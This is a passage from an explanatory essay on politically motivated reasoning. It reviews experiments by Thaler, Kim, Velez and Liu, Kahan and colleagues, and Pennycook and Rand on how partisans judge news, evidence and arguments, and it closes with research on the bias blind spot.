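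She reads "greater" in two of the four combinations, and True News is the source in one of those two, so the chance that her message came from True News is still 50 percent. The same is true if she reads "less". A Bayesian therefore learns nothing about the source from either message, and since she can't tell whether to believe it, she learns nothing about murder either.

This removes the problem that Dana and Rick illustrated. Rick had a good reason to doubt a newspaper that reported a fall in murder, because he thought a fall was unlikely. In Thaler's experiment, a participant has no such reason to doubt one message more than the other, because each message compares the answer with the participant's own midpoint. A Democratic supporter who guessed 49 is told either that the answer is greater than 49 or that it is less than 49. The two supporters disagree about murder, but each has said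 that the two messages they could receive are equally likely to be true.

The message is uninformative even to participants who don't think the two sources are equally common. According to Thaler's entry in a public trial registry, he told a third of participants that the chances were 50–50 and let the others form their own view. Suppose someone thinks 60 percent of messages come from True News. She should expect a true "greater" message with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and a false one with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so if she sees "greater", she should think it is 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent likely to be true. The same calculation gives 60 percent for "less". Her ratings may be higher than other people's, but they should not depend on which message she gets.

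Ordinary mistakes in handling probability, such as giving too much weight to prior beliefs or to new evidence, don't create a difference between the two messages either. The evidence here has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so overreacting to it by a factor of three still gives 0.

### What a wish adds

Thaler's model works in logarithms of odds. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, has a logit of 0. Because the message has no evidential weight, the likelihood ratio drops out of the equation and leaves

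$$\text{logit(trust)} = \text{logit(prior)} + \varphi d$$

The prior is the reader's belief, before she sees the message, that the source is True News. As before, $\varphi$ is susceptibility, and $d$ is how much more she would like the message to be true than false. A message is pro-party if it points toward the answer that suits the reader's party, and anti-party if it points away from it. For the Republican supporter, "greater" is pro-party because it implies that crime under Obama was worse than she guessed.

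Suppose that $\varphi d$ is 0.18 for a pro-party message and −0.18 for an anti-party one, and that the prior is 50 percent. The logit of the prior is then 0, so the logit of the trust rating equals the wish term, $\varphi d$. A logit of 0.18 means odds of about 1.2 to 1, or a trust rating of 54.5 percent. A logit of −0.18 gives 45.5 percent, which is 9 percentage points lower.

We can infer only the product of $\varphi$ and $d$ from the ratings, not each one separately. Someone who cares a lot about a topic but is swayed little by her wishes can give the same ratings as someone who cares less but is swayed more.

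In this experiment, a person's trust in a message implies a belief about the murder rate, because True News messages are always true and Fake News messages are always false. If she gives "greater than 56" a 54.5 percent chance of being true, she also gives the rate a 54.5 percent chance of being above 56. If she instead reads "less than 56" and gives it a 45.5 percent chance of being true, that again implies a 54.5 percent chance that the rate is above 56. Either message moves her toward her party's answer, because she believes the one she likes and takes the other as a sign that the opposite is true.

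Anyone who knew these numbers about herself could therefore predict, before opening the message, which way it would shift her beliefs. In Dorst's word puzzle, people could foresee a drift in their beliefs and still be reasoning well, because the puzzle contained real evidence that was hard to interpret. That defence doesn't apply to Thaler's message, which contains no evidence and no hidden flaw to search for.

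### How large the gap was

The analysis includes only participants who passed checks on attention and understanding. In one check, participants were asked for the current year and received a message about it, which anyone who understood the task could judge with certainty. Of the 987 participants who passed, 897 favoured one of the two parties, and Thaler's main results are for this group.

On the political questions, party supporters rated pro-party messages 9 points higher for trust than anti-party messages. The standard error, or how far chance alone would typically move such an estimate, was 0.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the whole gap.

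The experiment also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, on which neither party has a preferred answer. Ratings of those messages fell between the ratings of pro-party and anti-party messages, so people seem both to have trusted welcome messages too much and to have trusted unwelcome ones too little. The gap between pro-party and anti-party ratings was also wider among people who felt more strongly about their party, as we would expect if it comes from what people want to be true.

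A 9-point gap is small enough that people could miss it in their own ratings. The scale moved in steps of 10 points, so nobody could enter 54.5 percent. Someone would show the average bias if she usually answered 5/10 but chose 6/10 for a little under half of the pro-party messages and 4/10 for a little under half of the anti-party ones. Each answer looks reasonable on its own, and she would have to compare all her ratings with her politics to see the pattern. The same average could also come from a few people with a strong bias and a majority with none.

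Thaler also found that people spent nearly the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages. Taber and Lodge's students, by contrast, spent extra time objecting to arguments they disliked. A one-line message offers little to object to, so people apparently lean toward the welcome answer even without that kind of scrutiny. Someone who thinks motivated reasoning means working hard to explain away bad news would find no sign of it in her own behaviour here. Time is a crude measure, though, since two people can use the same ten seconds quite differently.

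### Which topics showed it

The experiment covered nine political topics. For each one Thaler decided which direction would suit each party.

| Topic | What participants estimated | Suits Republicans | Suits Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | Murder rate at the end of Obama's presidency | Higher | Lower |
| Immigration | Violent crime in Germany after refugees arrived | Higher | Lower |
| Income mobility | Share of children from poor families who moved up after Reagan's tax cuts | Higher | Lower |
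| Racial discrimination | How often employers called back job applicants with typically Black names | Higher | Lower |
| Gender | Girls' grades in mathematics | Lower | Higher |
| Climate change | Share of scientists who blame human activity | Lower | Higher |
| Gun laws | Homicides in Australia after it tightened its gun laws | Higher | Lower |
| Media bias | Share of Republicans among journalists who belong to a main party | Lower | Higher |
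| Party performance | How one party's supporters scored in the study compared with the other's | Republicans ahead | Democrats ahead |

Party supporters trusted pro-party messages more on eight of the nine topics. The exception was media bias, where it is also hardest to say what people want to be true. A Republican might like to hear that few journalists are Republicans, because it would explain hostile coverage, or might dislike hearing that the other side runs the newsrooms. If Republicans differ on this, their biases will cancel out in the average. The lack of a gap may therefore mean that Thaler guessed the motive wrongly, and it doesn't show that people judge news about the press fairly.

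This flexibility would be a problem if a researcher could choose the directions after seeing the results. Thaler registered the experiment in May 2020, almost two years after he collected the data, so the registration doesn't rule that out. But for most topics, it is hard to imagine anyone assigning the directions differently. The main comparison also follows from the design, because the only reason to tell people that their median is too high or too low is to compare how much they trust the two messages.

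A replication is a better safeguard. When Thaler ran the test again in 2019, the overall effect held up but was smaller. The gap was 7.1 points on questions with the same wording as in 2018, somewhat below the original, and 3.5 points on questions he had changed, less than half the original. Crime and gender no longer showed a statistically significant gap, and media bias again showed none. In the 2022 version of the paper, the replication table reprints the 2018 estimates, and the 2019 figures are in the text and notes.

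The crime question shows why results on any single topic call for caution. Murder under Obama is the easiest example for following the design, and in 2018 the result matched the model's prediction, but a year later the gap on crime was too small to distinguish from chance. Each topic's estimate rests on far fewer ratings than the overall figure, so some gaps will appear in one sample and not in another even if the bias is real on every topic. The drop from 7.1 to 3.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the wording of a question affects how strongly people wish for a particular answer. Prior and colleagues found a hint of something similar when they added the president's name to questions about the economy.

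### Trusting the wrong source

Participants trusted false messages about 6 points more than true ones. A message on its own gives no clue about its source, so people who were guessing would have trusted both kinds equally.

A true message always points from a person's first guess toward the right answer, and a false one points away from it. So when people's errors already lean toward their party, the true message is unwelcome and the false one is welcome. The average Republican supporter guessed a murder rate of 55.9 when the answer was 53, so the true message was "less", which was unwelcome to a Republican. The average Democratic supporter guessed 49.6, so the true message was "greater", which was unwelcome to a Democrat.

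That doesn't happen on every question. Republicans greatly overestimated how many Republicans work in newsrooms, so the true message on that topic should have pleased them. Each party's average guesses on crime, climate and the press give six cases, and the false message is pro-party in four of them. If that ratio held throughout, false messages would be pro-party two-thirds of the time and true ones one-third of the time. A 9-point gap between pro-party and anti-party messages would then give false messages an advantage of only 3 points, half of what Thaler observed.

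This is a rough calculation from three questions, but it suggests that party doesn't fully explain the results. Some people may want to believe things that Thaler's table doesn't assign to their party, and these wishes could also have shaped their first guesses. A participant who badly overestimates a figure may want it to be large, whatever her politics, and so welcome a message that it is larger still. She may also enjoy hearing that her opinion didn't go far enough, which is closer to what Kahan calls confirmation bias. Letting either preference affect her judgment of the message would be an error by Bayes' rule, but neither is necessarily political.

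Trusting the wrong source lowered participants' scores, and so their chance of a bonus. For a trust rating $a$ between 0 and 1, participants scored $100(1-(1-a)^2)$ points if the source was True News and $100(1-a^2)$ if it was Fake News. A rating of 5/10 earns 75 points in either case. Each percentage point of extra trust that people give to false messages over true ones lowers their average score by half a point, so a gap of 6 percentage points lowers it by 3 points. Ratings that stray from 5/10 lower it a little further. Participants would have scored higher on the political questions if they had ignored the messages and answered 5/10 every time.

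Failing to give the safe answer doesn't prove that a person was unaware of her bias. She might not have worked out that the messages were uninformative, which takes some skill with probability. But someone who knew that her politics would affect her ratings could have taken a simple precaution, with no downside, on every question.

### From trust to beliefs and confidence

Half of the participants, chosen at random, could bid for a message on one question, and the other half had to guess the answer again after seeing the message. A Bayesian would repeat her first guess, because she has learned nothing. The participants who guessed again were more likely to move their guess in the direction of the message when it was pro-party than when it was anti-party. The bias therefore affected their answers to the factual question as well as their ratings of the source.

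A message with no information can move people's estimates in opposite directions, even when they start with the same belief. Suppose that a Republican and a Democrat both guess that the rate is 54, and both then read "greater than 54". The Republican thinks there is a 54.5 percent chance that the message is true, so he raises his estimate slightly. The Democrat thinks there is a 45.5 percent chance that it is true, which makes a rate below 54 more likely in her view, so she lowers hers.

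Thaler measured polarization by whether participants' beliefs moved toward or away from the whole group's average belief. Party supporters who already lean toward their party's answer tend to start on that side of the average, so a pro-party message usually points them further from it. Because they trust such messages more, their beliefs move away from the average.

A single message has a slight effect, but the effect can build up. Suppose every empty message about the same claim multiplies a person's odds by 1.2 in the direction she prefers, and she never checks the answer. If she wants the claim to be true and starts at even odds, ten messages bring her to about 6 to 1, or 86 percent sure. Someone who starts at the same odds but wants the claim to be false would give it a 14 percent chance after the same ten messages. Thaler didn't test this, and people might discount the tenth message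 more than the first. But a bias too small to notice in any one judgement could produce a wide disagreement over years of news.

The two readers in this example are also far too confident, since neither has learned anything. Thaler finds this kind of overconfidence in his data and argues that motivated reasoning helps explain it. Participants gave a lower and an upper figure with each guess, and the correct answer should fall between them half the time. If it falls there less often, participants are surer of their knowledge than they should be, which economists call overprecision.

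Overconfidence can also mean thinking too highly of one's own ability. Participants estimated how well they had done compared with others in the study, then received a message that they had done better or worse than they thought. They trusted the message more when it was good news about themselves, as they had when it favored their party.

### Good news without politics

Motivated reasoning about politics and self-esteem could be part of a general tendency to trust good news. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested this with more than 1,500 participants and about 5,600 judgements. He chose topics on which nearly everyone would prefer the same answer, such as cancer survival rates, infant mortality and how happy other people are. A higher survival rate is good news, but it doesn't reflect well or badly on the reader or the reader's party.

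People trusted good news on these topics no more than bad news. The estimated difference was close to zero, and precise enough to rule out a general preference for good news of 3 points or more, a third of the 9-point gap for politics and performance.

The result makes it hard to explain the political gap as ordinary wishful thinking. Most people presumably care more about whether cancer patients survive than about the latitude of the country or teenage girls' grades in mathematics. Yet wishes distorted judgement about girls' grades in the 2018 experiment and not about cancer. A political answer can also matter to people because it vindicates their side or, as Kahan proposes, protects their standing in a group. Thaler's finding doesn't settle which of these reasons is at work, but it is consistent with the idea that wishes distort judgement only when people have a personal or social stake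 in the answer.

It also supports the method. If something in the procedure led people to favour attractive messages whatever their content, they should have done so with cancer and infant mortality too.

### Other ways to produce nine points

The argument that a Bayesian learns nothing depends on her first guess being her true median. If it isn't, the two messages aren't equally plausible to her. When the sources are equally likely, her trust in "greater than 56" should equal the probability she gives to the answer being above 56. So an unbiased person would give ratings of 54.5 and 45.5 percent if she thought there was a 54.5 percent chance that the answer lay on her party's side of her guess.

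Lopsided beliefs could cause this. Suppose a Republican thinks the murder rate probably rose slightly, but sees a small chance that it fell a great deal. That small chance pulls her average expectation below her median. If she misunderstands the instructions and reports her average, she will honestly find "greater" more believable. A Democrat whose beliefs have the opposite shape will honestly find "less" more believable. A long tail on one side pushes either the lower or the upper figure further from the guess, so Thaler used those figures to test whether skewed beliefs could account for the gap, and they could not.

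The names of the sources may also have misled some participants. By June 2018, Donald Trump had spent more than a year using "fake news" as an insult for coverage he disliked. Some participants may have taken Fake News to mean outlets that are hostile to their party, rather than a source that always reverses the truth, whichever party that favors. Such a person would see an anti-party message as real evidence that the source was Fake News. But this misreading wouldn't explain why people also trusted messages about their own performance more when they were flattering. The check about the current year also removed people who hadn't understood how the sources worked.

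Payment alone cannot as easily rule out cheering for a party, because under the scoring rule small distortions barely lower the expected score. A person who believes the chance is 50 percent but answers 10/10 in support of her side expects to score 50 points instead of 75. If she could answer 54.5 percent, she would lose only 0.2 of a point. Money therefore discourages extreme cheering but does little to stop a participant from nudging some ratings in her party's favour.

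The order of the steps gives a better reason for doubt. People would most obviously cheer in their first guess, where a Republican can claim that murder soared under Obama. If she reports 60 when she believes 56, she will think the answer is probably below 60, so her honest rating of the message "greater than 60" will be under 50 percent. Cheering in the first guess therefore shrinks the gap in trust or even reverses it. To produce the 9-point gap, people would have to guess the murder rate honestly and then start cheering moments later when they rate the source.

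The remaining possibility is that people's first guesses lean against their own party, the reverse of cheering. A Republican who really thinks the rate was 56 might guess lower because she is trying to be fair, or because she suspects her hunches about Obama are unreliable. She would then have an honest reason to think the answer is greater than her guess. She is a version of the unbiased twin in Little's argument, who reaches the same conclusions as the motivated reasoner from a different prior.

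The lean could be small. Suppose her beliefs follow a bell curve centred on 56, with the middle half between 48 and 64. If she put down 54.7 instead of 56, she would see a 54.5 percent chance that the answer was above her guess, and her trust ratings would show the average bias even without any distortion. If she shifted her lower and upper figures by the same amount, nobody could detect the shift from those figures.

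Some people do lean this way. In the 2008 survey by Prior and colleagues, a request to be accurate increased the share of errors that went against people's own party, and Thaler paid his participants to be accurate. But to explain the results, the lean would have to appear on most of the political topics and grow with partisanship, so that the strongest supporters corrected themselves the most. People would also have to understate their own ability and then trust the message about their performance that corrected them. Motivated reasoning explains all of these results with one assumption, so it is the likelier account.

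If the lean were the cause, the 9 points would come from people who expected their politics to bias their guesses and tried to correct for it. That would suggest nearly the opposite about whether people notice their own bias.

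## How strong is the bias when the evidence is real, and does reasoning skill reduce it?

Articles and statistics carry information, unlike Thaler's messages, so people ought to change their minds somewhat when they read them. Experiments with real evidence test whether people respond as much to evidence against their party's view as to evidence for it. Most of the recent ones find that people do in calm settings, but not when they are angry or have a position to defend.

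### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction made some committed conservatives believe it more firmly. They called this the backfire effect. Together with the Stanford death penalty study, it suggested that giving partisans the facts might harden their existing views.

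Later researchers had trouble finding the backfire effect, as *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) describes. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found that the corrections generally made beliefs more accurate. Another researcher repeated one of Nyhan and Reifler's later experiments and saw no backfire. Nyhan himself co-wrote one of the studies that failed to find the effect.

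In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), Alexander Coppock reported that people in a wide range of survey experiments moved toward the evidence by about the same amount, whatever they had believed beforehand. Suppose that support for the death penalty averages 80 out of 100 among conservatives and 40 among liberals, and that an article against it lowers these figures to 77 and 37. Both groups have responded to the article, but they are still 40 points apart, so a lasting partisan gap doesn't show that people ignore evidence.

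People can move in the same direction and still be biased. The two readers of the climate study both moved toward it, but the willing one moved three times as far as the reluctant one. Coppock's data count against a strong bias because the movements were similar in size.

Coppock's experiments left out party cues, which might have triggered a directional motive. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand added such cues by telling people that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, opposed the position a message argued for. The messages persuaded people nearly as much as they did without the cues.

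In 2008 Matthew Baum and Phil Gussin gave people the same news transcript, attributed to CNN, Fox News or an invented station. Readers' opinions of the network affected how slanted they thought the report was. But someone who believes that Fox favours Republicans has an honest reason to expect slant in its reports, so the result doesn't show whether readers were influenced by what they wanted to be true or by what they believed about the source.

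### Does it matter which comes first?

A Bayesian who learns two things about a proposal should reach the same belief whichever she learns first, because multiplying by two likelihood ratios gives the same answer in either order. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses this rule to test for bias with realistic information. If hearing that her party supports a proposal makes a voter want it to be good, she should read later arguments more favourably, so the endorsement should have more effect when it comes before the arguments than when it comes after them.

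Researchers showed 1,500 Democrats and Republicans six real state ballot measures each, including a 2024 proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. All six had supporters and opponents in both parties, so the researchers could truthfully name two Democrats in favour and two Republicans against, or the reverse. Participants also read a short argument for or against each measure, and the endorsements and argument appeared in random order.

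Participants said they were about 12 points more likely to vote for a measure when their own party endorsed it than when the other party did. An argument for the measure, rather than against it, raised that likelihood by 5.5 points. Participants also rated arguments about 10 points higher for quality, out of 100, when the arguments agreed with their initial view. A voter who usually agrees with her party gets real information from its endorsement, so results like these may not show motivated reasoning, although researchers have often read them that way.

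Putting the endorsement first made no detectable difference. Its effect was slightly smaller in that position, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than about one point. People also remembered arguments that suited their party's position no better than other arguments.

The test can detect a wish only if it changes how people take in later information. Someone who reads an argument, learns that her party rejects it and then talks herself out of it would show no order effect. The same is true of someone whose wish shifts her final answer once by a fixed factor, as Thaler's equation allows, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then 1.2 gives the same result as multiplying them by 1.2 and then 3. Little and Nunnari assume that people don't fully reweigh what they have already read, which is plausible for a 25-minute survey.

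A second experiment, with another 1,500 people, left the parties out. Each participant wrote an argument for or against a measure, with the side chosen at random, and could win a bonus for being persuasive. Half of the time participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information, and half of the time they learned it afterwards. Having to argue for a measure instead of against it raised their own support for it by 7.1 points when they learned their side after reading, and by 11.8 points when they learned it before.

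Being assigned a side at random gives people no evidence about whether the measure is good, so even the smaller effect is hard to justify. The extra 4.7 points suggest that people read differently once they know what they will have to defend. About half of the extra effect appeared while they were still reading. The rest may have arisen simply because people who learned their side early could shift toward it twice, once on hearing it and again while writing.

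Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing brings out motivated reasoning more than partisanship does, and they suspect that politicians and activists are more prone to it than ordinary voters. But the parties had no fixed positions on the measures in the study, so the endorsements may not have made anyone want a measure to be good. The first experiment is therefore weaker evidence about abortion or immigration.

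### Anger and insults

Kim chose a topic that did divide the parties, the health care law known as Obamacare, and wrote articles about whether it was raising or lowering health costs. In his first experiment, in 2016, about 1,500 people read one of these articles or an unrelated text. Every article that contradicted a party's position moved that party's supporters toward the article's conclusion. On average, the articles narrowed the gap in attitudes toward the law by 4 points out of 100. Weak evidence moved people less than strong evidence but was no more divisive. When Kim questioned some of the participants again, roughly 80 and 160 days later, they had forgotten welcome facts as readily as unwelcome ones.

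In the second experiment, in 2018, he varied people's feelings about the parties before they read anything. Some of the 4,506 participants wrote about why their own party disappointed them, and others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. Some of the articles also contained insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic", while giving the same facts.

| Average shift toward the article's conclusion, in points out of 100 | Article suits the reader's party | Article goes against the reader's party |
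|---|---|---|
| Calm setting | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile setting | 7 | 3 |

In the calm setting, reading the same article brought Democrats and Republicans about 2 points closer together, a change small enough to be chance. In the hostile settings, it moved them about 5 points further apart.

Distrust of an insulting writer can't explain all of this, because a polite article defending the law also failed to move Republicans who had just written about their dislike of Democrats. The same article produced a 6-point shift among Republicans who had written about their own party's faults. An honest reason for that difference is hard to find, although writing about a party's failings might remind people of facts relevant to its policies.

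Asking people to criticise their own party could make them unusually open to the other side, so the calm setting wasn't neutral. The first experiment reduces this concern, because it had no writing task and found much the same pattern.

Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026), in *Us vs Them*, found that drawing attention to a conflict can divide people even without new information. In their study of 12,960 Americans, drawing attention to an economic or a cultural conflict increased disagreement on a range of political issues by 8 to 35 percent. Their explanation is that people move toward a stereotype of the group they feel they belong to in that conflict. Kim's writing task alone did not divide opinions of Obamacare in this way, perhaps because most people had settled views on it by 2018.

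Defenders of the backfire effect could still say that researchers had tested the wrong issues, because people might harden their views only on issues they care about deeply. In *The Fairest Test*, a short memoir of the project, Velez writes that he wanted to give the theory its most generous possible test. That meant asking each person what they cared about and writing new arguments about it. Nobody could do this by hand for thousands of people, so Velez and Liu used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write the arguments.

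In the first of their five experiments, participants described an issue that mattered to them and their position on it. On average, they were 97 percent certain of that position. The model then wrote short arguments for and against it. When people saw only opposing arguments, a quarter of their written responses were disparaging, compared with 9 percent when they saw only supportive ones. Yet they became no more extreme or certain, even when the researchers had encouraged them to think about what the arguments meant to them rather than whether the arguments were accurate.

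A third experiment used a full paragraph of passionate but civil rebuttal, which weakened people's agreement with their own position by half a point on a seven-point scale. The fourth had the model attack what the person had said, and the results reversed. One participant who wanted free public college read that it was time to "stop expecting handouts". People who read such attacks became more willing to defend their position in public and to make sacrifices for it.

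Velez and Liu had also changed their attitude scales, because so many people were already at the top of the old ones. The fifth experiment used the new scales to compare civil and vitriolic arguments. The civil arguments made people less ready to defend their position. The vitriolic arguments made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position, but no readier to defend it.

These scales don't measure belief in factual claims. Someone who has just read an insult may want to fight harder for free college without believing anything new about it. The experiments show that abuse can make people more committed to their positions, which is a narrower result than Nyhan and Reifler's claim that corrections strengthen false beliefs.

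### Disliking an argument and being moved by it

Participants in Velez and Liu's experiments disparaged some arguments, but those arguments didn't harden their views. Studies that measure only what people think of an argument may therefore overstate how closed-minded people are.

*For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* reports three experiments by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann. Participants rated how true they thought eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and then rated the quality of one argument about each. The good arguments gave relevant evidence, while the bad ones were circular or appealed to popularity, tradition or a famous person. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but their ratings depended more on whether they agreed with the argument. In the first experiment, agreement had roughly three times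 as much effect as quality, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*.

That ratio depends on what the researchers compared, because it sets the gap between people who strongly accepted and strongly rejected a claim against the gap between the good and bad arguments the researchers had written. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have looked more important. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024) reported a ratio of about 2.5 for an earlier version of the task.

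In the third experiment, which is more revealing, some arguments contradicted themselves. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach opposite conclusions. Participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. The evidence was the same, so they must have been reacting to the conclusion. They may have wanted it to be true, but a reader who is already sure of a conclusion may also skim the argument for it and miss the contradiction.

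### How this fits with the nine-point gap

Strong evidence can hide a bias of the size Thaler found. Suppose two people think a claim is as likely to be true as false, then see evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. An unbiased person would end at 75 percent. In Thaler's experiment, people's preferences shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.2, on average, in the direction they preferred. Someone who liked the claim would end at 78 percent, and someone who disliked it at 71. Both would have moved so far from 50 percent that a researcher might fairly describe them as persuaded.

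That doesn't explain Kim's calm setting, where articles moved people only 4 to 6 points. Suppose an article would take an unbiased reader from 50 to 55 percent. With a bias as large as Thaler's, a reader who welcomed the article would go to about 59 percent, and one who didn't would stay near 50. Kim found instead that unwelcome articles persuaded people at least as much as welcome ones. His scales aren't probabilities, so the comparison is rough, but a bias that large should have been visible.

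Perhaps people's wishes had already shaped their opinions of Obamacare, which they had been hearing about for six years by 2016. Kim measured only the effect of one more article. Thaler's participants had to judge a message that was new to them, with nothing else to go on, so their wishes could affect their answers more.

Data from *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. The study gave 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and Britain a 16-question quiz, mostly about contested topics such as immigration and climate change. On each contested topic, the correct answers suited one side for half of the questions and the other side for the rest. For example, an opponent of immigration might be tempted to say that more than 20 percent of people in Britain are Muslim, which is false. Separate survey questions showed which side,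 if any, each person took on each topic.

People taking a quiz were 18 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their own view. They then retook it with a hint for each question, knowing that the hints were right 75 percent of the time. When a hint contradicted their first answer, they were 3.6 points more likely to switch if it pointed toward their own view than if it pointed away from it. The gap in how they handled new evidence was therefore much smaller than the gap in what they already believed.

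The 18 points aren't all bias. Someone may oppose immigration partly because they sincerely believe that a fifth of the country is Muslim, and would then give the wrong answer honestly. The 3.6 points come closer to measuring motivated reasoning, though people who hold a view firmly also have an honest reason to resist a hint that contradicts it.

Participants' general reluctance to change their answers was a bigger problem than politics. They got half of the answers right the first time, about what they would have got by guessing. They would have averaged 12 out of 16 if they had adopted every hint, but they switched only 31 percent of the time when a hint disagreed with them, and averaged 9.3. Among participants who weren't underconfident, the more they overestimated their first score, the less likely they were to switch.

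### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan argued that people who are good at reasoning are more biased, because skill also helps them defend the answer they want. He, Ellen Peters, Erica Dawson and Paul Slovic tested this in an experiment on 1,111 American adults, published in 2017 as *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. Participants took a short test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, and then saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream.

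| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

Patients who used the cream were less likely to get better. Of the 298 who used it, 223 got better (75 percent), compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't (84 percent). The cream can seem to work at a glance because 223 is the largest number in the table, but many more patients used the cream than went without it, so the right comparison is between proportions. Most participants got this kind of problem wrong, and the more numerate ones did better.

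Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results for cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public. Crime fell in 75 percent of the cities with a ban and 84 percent of those without one, so the ban seems to have made crime worse. There was also a version with the column headings swapped, in which the correct conclusion was that the ban reduced crime.

Numerate people did well on the gun problem mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were about 45 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it favoured their side than when it went against it. Among less numerate partisans, the difference was about 25 points.

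Kahan and his colleagues explained this by how people decide when to stop thinking. In the first gun version, a numerate Democrat sees that the ban apparently worked and looks no further. A numerate Republican dislikes that conclusion, checks the proportions and finds that it is wrong. When the headings are swapped, the Republican stops too early and the Democrat checks the proportions. People with weak numeracy are less able to do the calculation, so wanting to check helps them less.

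People who want a gun ban to work also tend to believe that it does, so the experiment has the same problem that Tappin and colleagues identified in other studies. As Dorst argues about looking for flaws, it can be sensible to check a surprising result more carefully than an expected one. Kahan's team also did not pay people to report what the numbers showed, so some of the wrong answers may have been cheerleading of the kind Khanna and Sood found.

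The result has also been hard to replicate. The main claim, that the partisan difference grows with numeracy, depended on the 20-point gap between 45 and 25 points. The margin of error on that gap was about 16 points, so the true figure could have been close to zero. In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues ran a larger, preregistered replication and failed to reproduce the effect. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. The idea that clever people are the most biased is therefore much less certain than the attention it received suggests.

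### What skill improves

Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued the opposite in *Lazy, Not Biased* (2019). Across two studies, they asked 3,446 people to judge real and fake news headlines. The participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

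People who did better on the test were better at telling real headlines from fake ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If they had been using their ability to defend their party, they should have been more likely to believe false headlines that suited it. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news mostly because they don't stop to think. With Bence Bago, they later had people judge headlines in a hurry and then again with time to reflect. The extra time reduced belief in false headlines, whichever party the headlines favoured.

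Someone can be good at telling true headlines from false ones and still be biased. Suppose a reader rates every headline that suits her party 9 points too high, whether it is true or false. She will still rate the true ones above the false ones by the right amount. Pennycook and Rand's participants who scored high on the reasoning test were more accurate, but the link between the score and belief in a headline didn't depend on how well the headline matched the reader's politics. So there was no sign that skill increased or reduced the lean toward their own side.

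Cefala and colleagues found the same thing in their quiz overall. They measured skill with 12 visual puzzles from a standard intelligence test and with level of education. On average, people scored 1.1 points higher on the quiz for each extra puzzle they solved, and 1.8 points higher for each step up a five-step education scale. Skilled people were more often right both when the answer contradicted their view and when it agreed with it, so the 18-point gap between the two kinds of question hardly changed. The gap was smaller among people who trusted institutions more, and larger among those who voted for far-left or far-right parties.

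The pattern differed by topic, however. On science questions, such as those about water fluoridation and 5G phone networks, the gap grew by about 4 points for each step of education. On immigration, it shrank by about the same amount. People who did better on the puzzles were also more swayed by their own views when they used the hints on the science questions. Cefala and colleagues suggest that opinions about science are more closely tied to identity among educated people, which would give them more reason to defend those opinions.

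They claim more broadly that bias is stronger on harder questions. They point out that another team, using a much easier quiz, estimated a gap of only about 2 points. The two quizzes differed in more than difficulty, so this claim is still a hypothesis to test. It also doesn't explain why education increased the gap on science but reduced it on immigration. The science result depends heavily on which questions the researchers chose, because there were only four, two with answers on each side.

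## Do people see the bias when they are asked about it?

When asked, people usually say they are less biased than other people, a pattern that Pronin, Lin and Ross named in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002).

The researchers first gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight tendencies that psychologists had already documented, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and judging new evidence by whether it fits one's views. The descriptions did not use the word "bias". On a scale from 1 to 9, the students' mean rating was 5.3 for their own susceptibility and 6.8 for the average American's.

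Stanford students may reason better than the average American, so the next year the researchers asked a new class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank from 1.4 points to 0.8.

The students did rate themselves slightly worse than their classmates on shortcomings that people can notice in themselves, such as procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, though that difference could be chance. In a survey about 16 biases, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less prone than others to biases that people seldom notice in themselves, and about equally prone to those they eventually become aware of. But the biases that are hard to notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so vanity could explain this pattern just as well as ignorance could.

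A follow-up study made it easy to admit bias. The researchers asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told these 79 that 70 to 80 percent of people overrate themselves in this way, and asked how the most accurate and objective measures would rate them. Only 19 expected a less flattering result. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or even too modest. Many of them may have been right, but probably not all, since they made up about two-thirds of the 91 students.

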